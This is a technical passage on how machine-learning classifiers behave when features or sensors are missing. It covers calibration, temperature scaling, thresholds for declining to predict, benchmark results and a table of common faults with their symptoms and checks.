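Paired comparisons can detect smaller differences than comparisons that treat the results as separate samples. Suppose two classifiers make 120 and 100 errors on the same 1,000 cases, a difference of 2 percentage points. If we treat the results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±2.7 points, which includes zero. If the classifiers disagree on only 40 cases, and one gets 30 of them right and the other 10, the paired interval is about ±1.2 points, which excludes zero.

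### Calibration and declining to predict

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% should be positive. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the engineer groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

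Deletion can make a classifier poorly calibrated without changing any of its decisions. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and a logistic classifier with no bias term splits its weight equally between them. If one sensor fails and reads zero, this halves the score and lowers a probability of 95% to 81%. The working sensor still provides all the original information, so the correct probability is still 95%.

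Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by a constant, called the temperature, fitted on validation data. Here a temperature of 0.5 for cases with one sensor missing restores the 95%, but it would make the probabilities for complete inputs too extreme. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* therefore fits a separate temperature for each of the seven combinations. With many features, there are too many patterns to fit a temperature for each, so it is more practical to fit one for each failed group or each range of the number of missing features.

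Temperature scaling cannot correct a shift towards one class, because dividing a score by a positive number never changes its sign. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) studies such shifts, which distort explanations that work by deleting features to see which ones matter. The correction it proposes outperformed temperature scaling. It also found that XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the shift worse on two medical data sets, so a classifier that accepts missing values may still produce unreliable probabilities.

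An imputer that estimates its own uncertainty needs a similar check. *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (2026) sorted cases into ten groups by predicted uncertainty and found that the actual error rose from each group to the next.

When missing features make errors too likely, the system should stop predicting and pass the case to a person or a simpler safeguard. The threshold depends on the cost of a wrong decision relative to a manual check. If a wrong decision costs ten times as much, the system should decline when the chance of error exceeds 10%. With normal noise, the two-sensor classifier is wrong 14.6% of the time without sensor 1 but only 0.08% of the time without sensor 2, so it should decline in the first case and continue in the second.

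A rule for each pattern of missing features is therefore better than a limit on how many can be missing. When there are too many patterns, the limit can be the highest rate on the deletion curve at which the upper end of the error's uncertainty interval is still acceptable. Brandt and colleagues measure a related point, the mildest fault at which a model does no better than always predicting the training average. Most systems should stop well before that point, but it marks an outer limit. Both rules require the system to detect its failures.

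### What recent benchmarks found

Brandt and colleagues' benchmark, MuViS-C, covers virtual sensing, in which a model estimates something hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. It has nine data sets and ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and readings stuck at one value. Each test corrupts one sensor at one of 20 severity levels. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the data sets. The first two columns give error relative to the best model on each data set, so they are not comparable with each other. The third gives each model's error under faults divided by its error without faults.

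| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Faults / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| Transformer | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |

Sensor dropout made the Transformer look more robust by lowering its ratio of error under faults to clean error, but its error under faults rose. The ratio fell because clean error rose by 27%. Any report of the ratio should therefore include the error itself.

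Most of these faults were silent and left false readings in place, which sensor dropout does not simulate. When the system detected the fault and replaced the sensor's readings with their training average, the dropout network's error was only 3.4% above its clean error, the smallest increase of any model on every data set. But its clean error is higher than the ordinary Transformer's, so it has the lower error after losing a sensor only if that loss raises the ordinary Transformer's error by more than about 31%.

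The training rate probably explains much of that increase in clean error. Brandt and colleagues chose the surviving sensors uniformly from all possible sets, which deletes about half of them on average. The motor racing data had 22 sensors, so only about one training example in 180,000 had at most one sensor missing, although every test had at most one faulty sensor. A rate closer to the test conditions might keep most of the benefit while raising the clean error less, but they did not vary the rate in the benchmark.

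*TabFSBench* tests heavier feature loss on 12 tabular datasets, with 24 models and up to 10,000 random combinations of missing features at each level. It replaces missing values with the feature's training average, or with its most common category if the feature is categorical. With 40% of the features missing in two-class problems, XGBoost lost 21.8% of its accuracy, CatBoost 10.5% and a plain neural network 6.2%. Among models without special training, XGBoost was the most robust in the sensor benchmark, where only one sensor failed at a time, so its rank in one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank under a different kind of feature loss.

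A model can also lose little accuracy because it was inaccurate to begin with. NODE, a neural network built to resemble decision trees, lost only 3.1% of its accuracy in the same test, but it ranked 22nd of the 24 models on complete data and 20th with 40% of the features missing.

The gap between training and test rates can change which method performs best, so tests should combine several training rates with several test rates, as Lee and colleagues did for MIRRAMS. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* did this on 36 data sets with missing values in both training and use. When missing values rose from 30% in training to 50% in use, its method, which learns imputation and prediction together, beat the best standard imputer in 82% of comparisons, by an average of 14 percentage points. When they rose from 10% to 30%, it won only 25% of comparisons and was 1.5 points worse on average.

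In the tests with mismatched rates, the standard imputers kept about 70% of the accuracy achieved with complete data, but guessing alone can keep much of that accuracy. With two equally common classes and 85% accuracy on complete data, guessing would keep 59%. Every deletion curve should therefore include a line for a predictor that ignores the features.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* tested models that warn of disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the plasma in a fusion experiment. When sensors failed just before a disruption, a recurrent network with zero filling raised no correct alarms, while average filling restored its detection rate to 100%. The fill values ranked differently when the benchmark measured forecasting error. But all 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so the benchmark could not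 measure false alarms, and a model that always raised the alarm would also have had a 100% detection rate.

### Common faults and their symptoms

Four mistakes account for many of the problems described so far, and the tests above can tell them apart.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill value | Losing one sensor moves most scores in the same direction | Repeat the test with values recorded during a real outage |
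| Rescaling mismatch | Scores are too small compared with the bias, even on complete inputs | Delete features at rate q and divide the survivors by 1−q; the error falls sharply |
| Independent masks for joint failures | Random deletions do little harm, but a failed hub does far more than the curve predicts | Mark each group's error on the deletion curve |
| Excessive blankout rate | The deletion curve is flat but starts too high | Retrain at a lower rate and compare errors at the real failure rate |

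Whether a model seems robust can depend entirely on the value used to fill in missing data. In the plasma benchmark, filling random gaps with zeros raised the recurrent network's error by 57%, but repeating the last reading instead removed nearly all of that increase. Repeating the last reading helped little when the gap came at the end of the recording, where new readings mattered most for the forecast.

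A rescaling mismatch and an excessive blankout rate both raise the clean error. Refitting the slope and intercept of the score on validation data largely fixes the mismatch, but it can't fix an excessive rate, because the weights are then in the wrong proportions.

Independent masks are the easiest of the four mistakes to overlook, because the usual random test also deletes features independently. With eight features on two hubs and a blankout rate of 5%, independent masks delete exactly the four features of a given hub in about one example in 200,000, while the hub itself fails 5% of the time. The plasma benchmark includes a real case, in which two instruments share a trigger and both start late when it fires late. The benchmark describes their gaps as identical in every run it sampled, but its averages of 14.4% and 15.0% show that they differed slightly.
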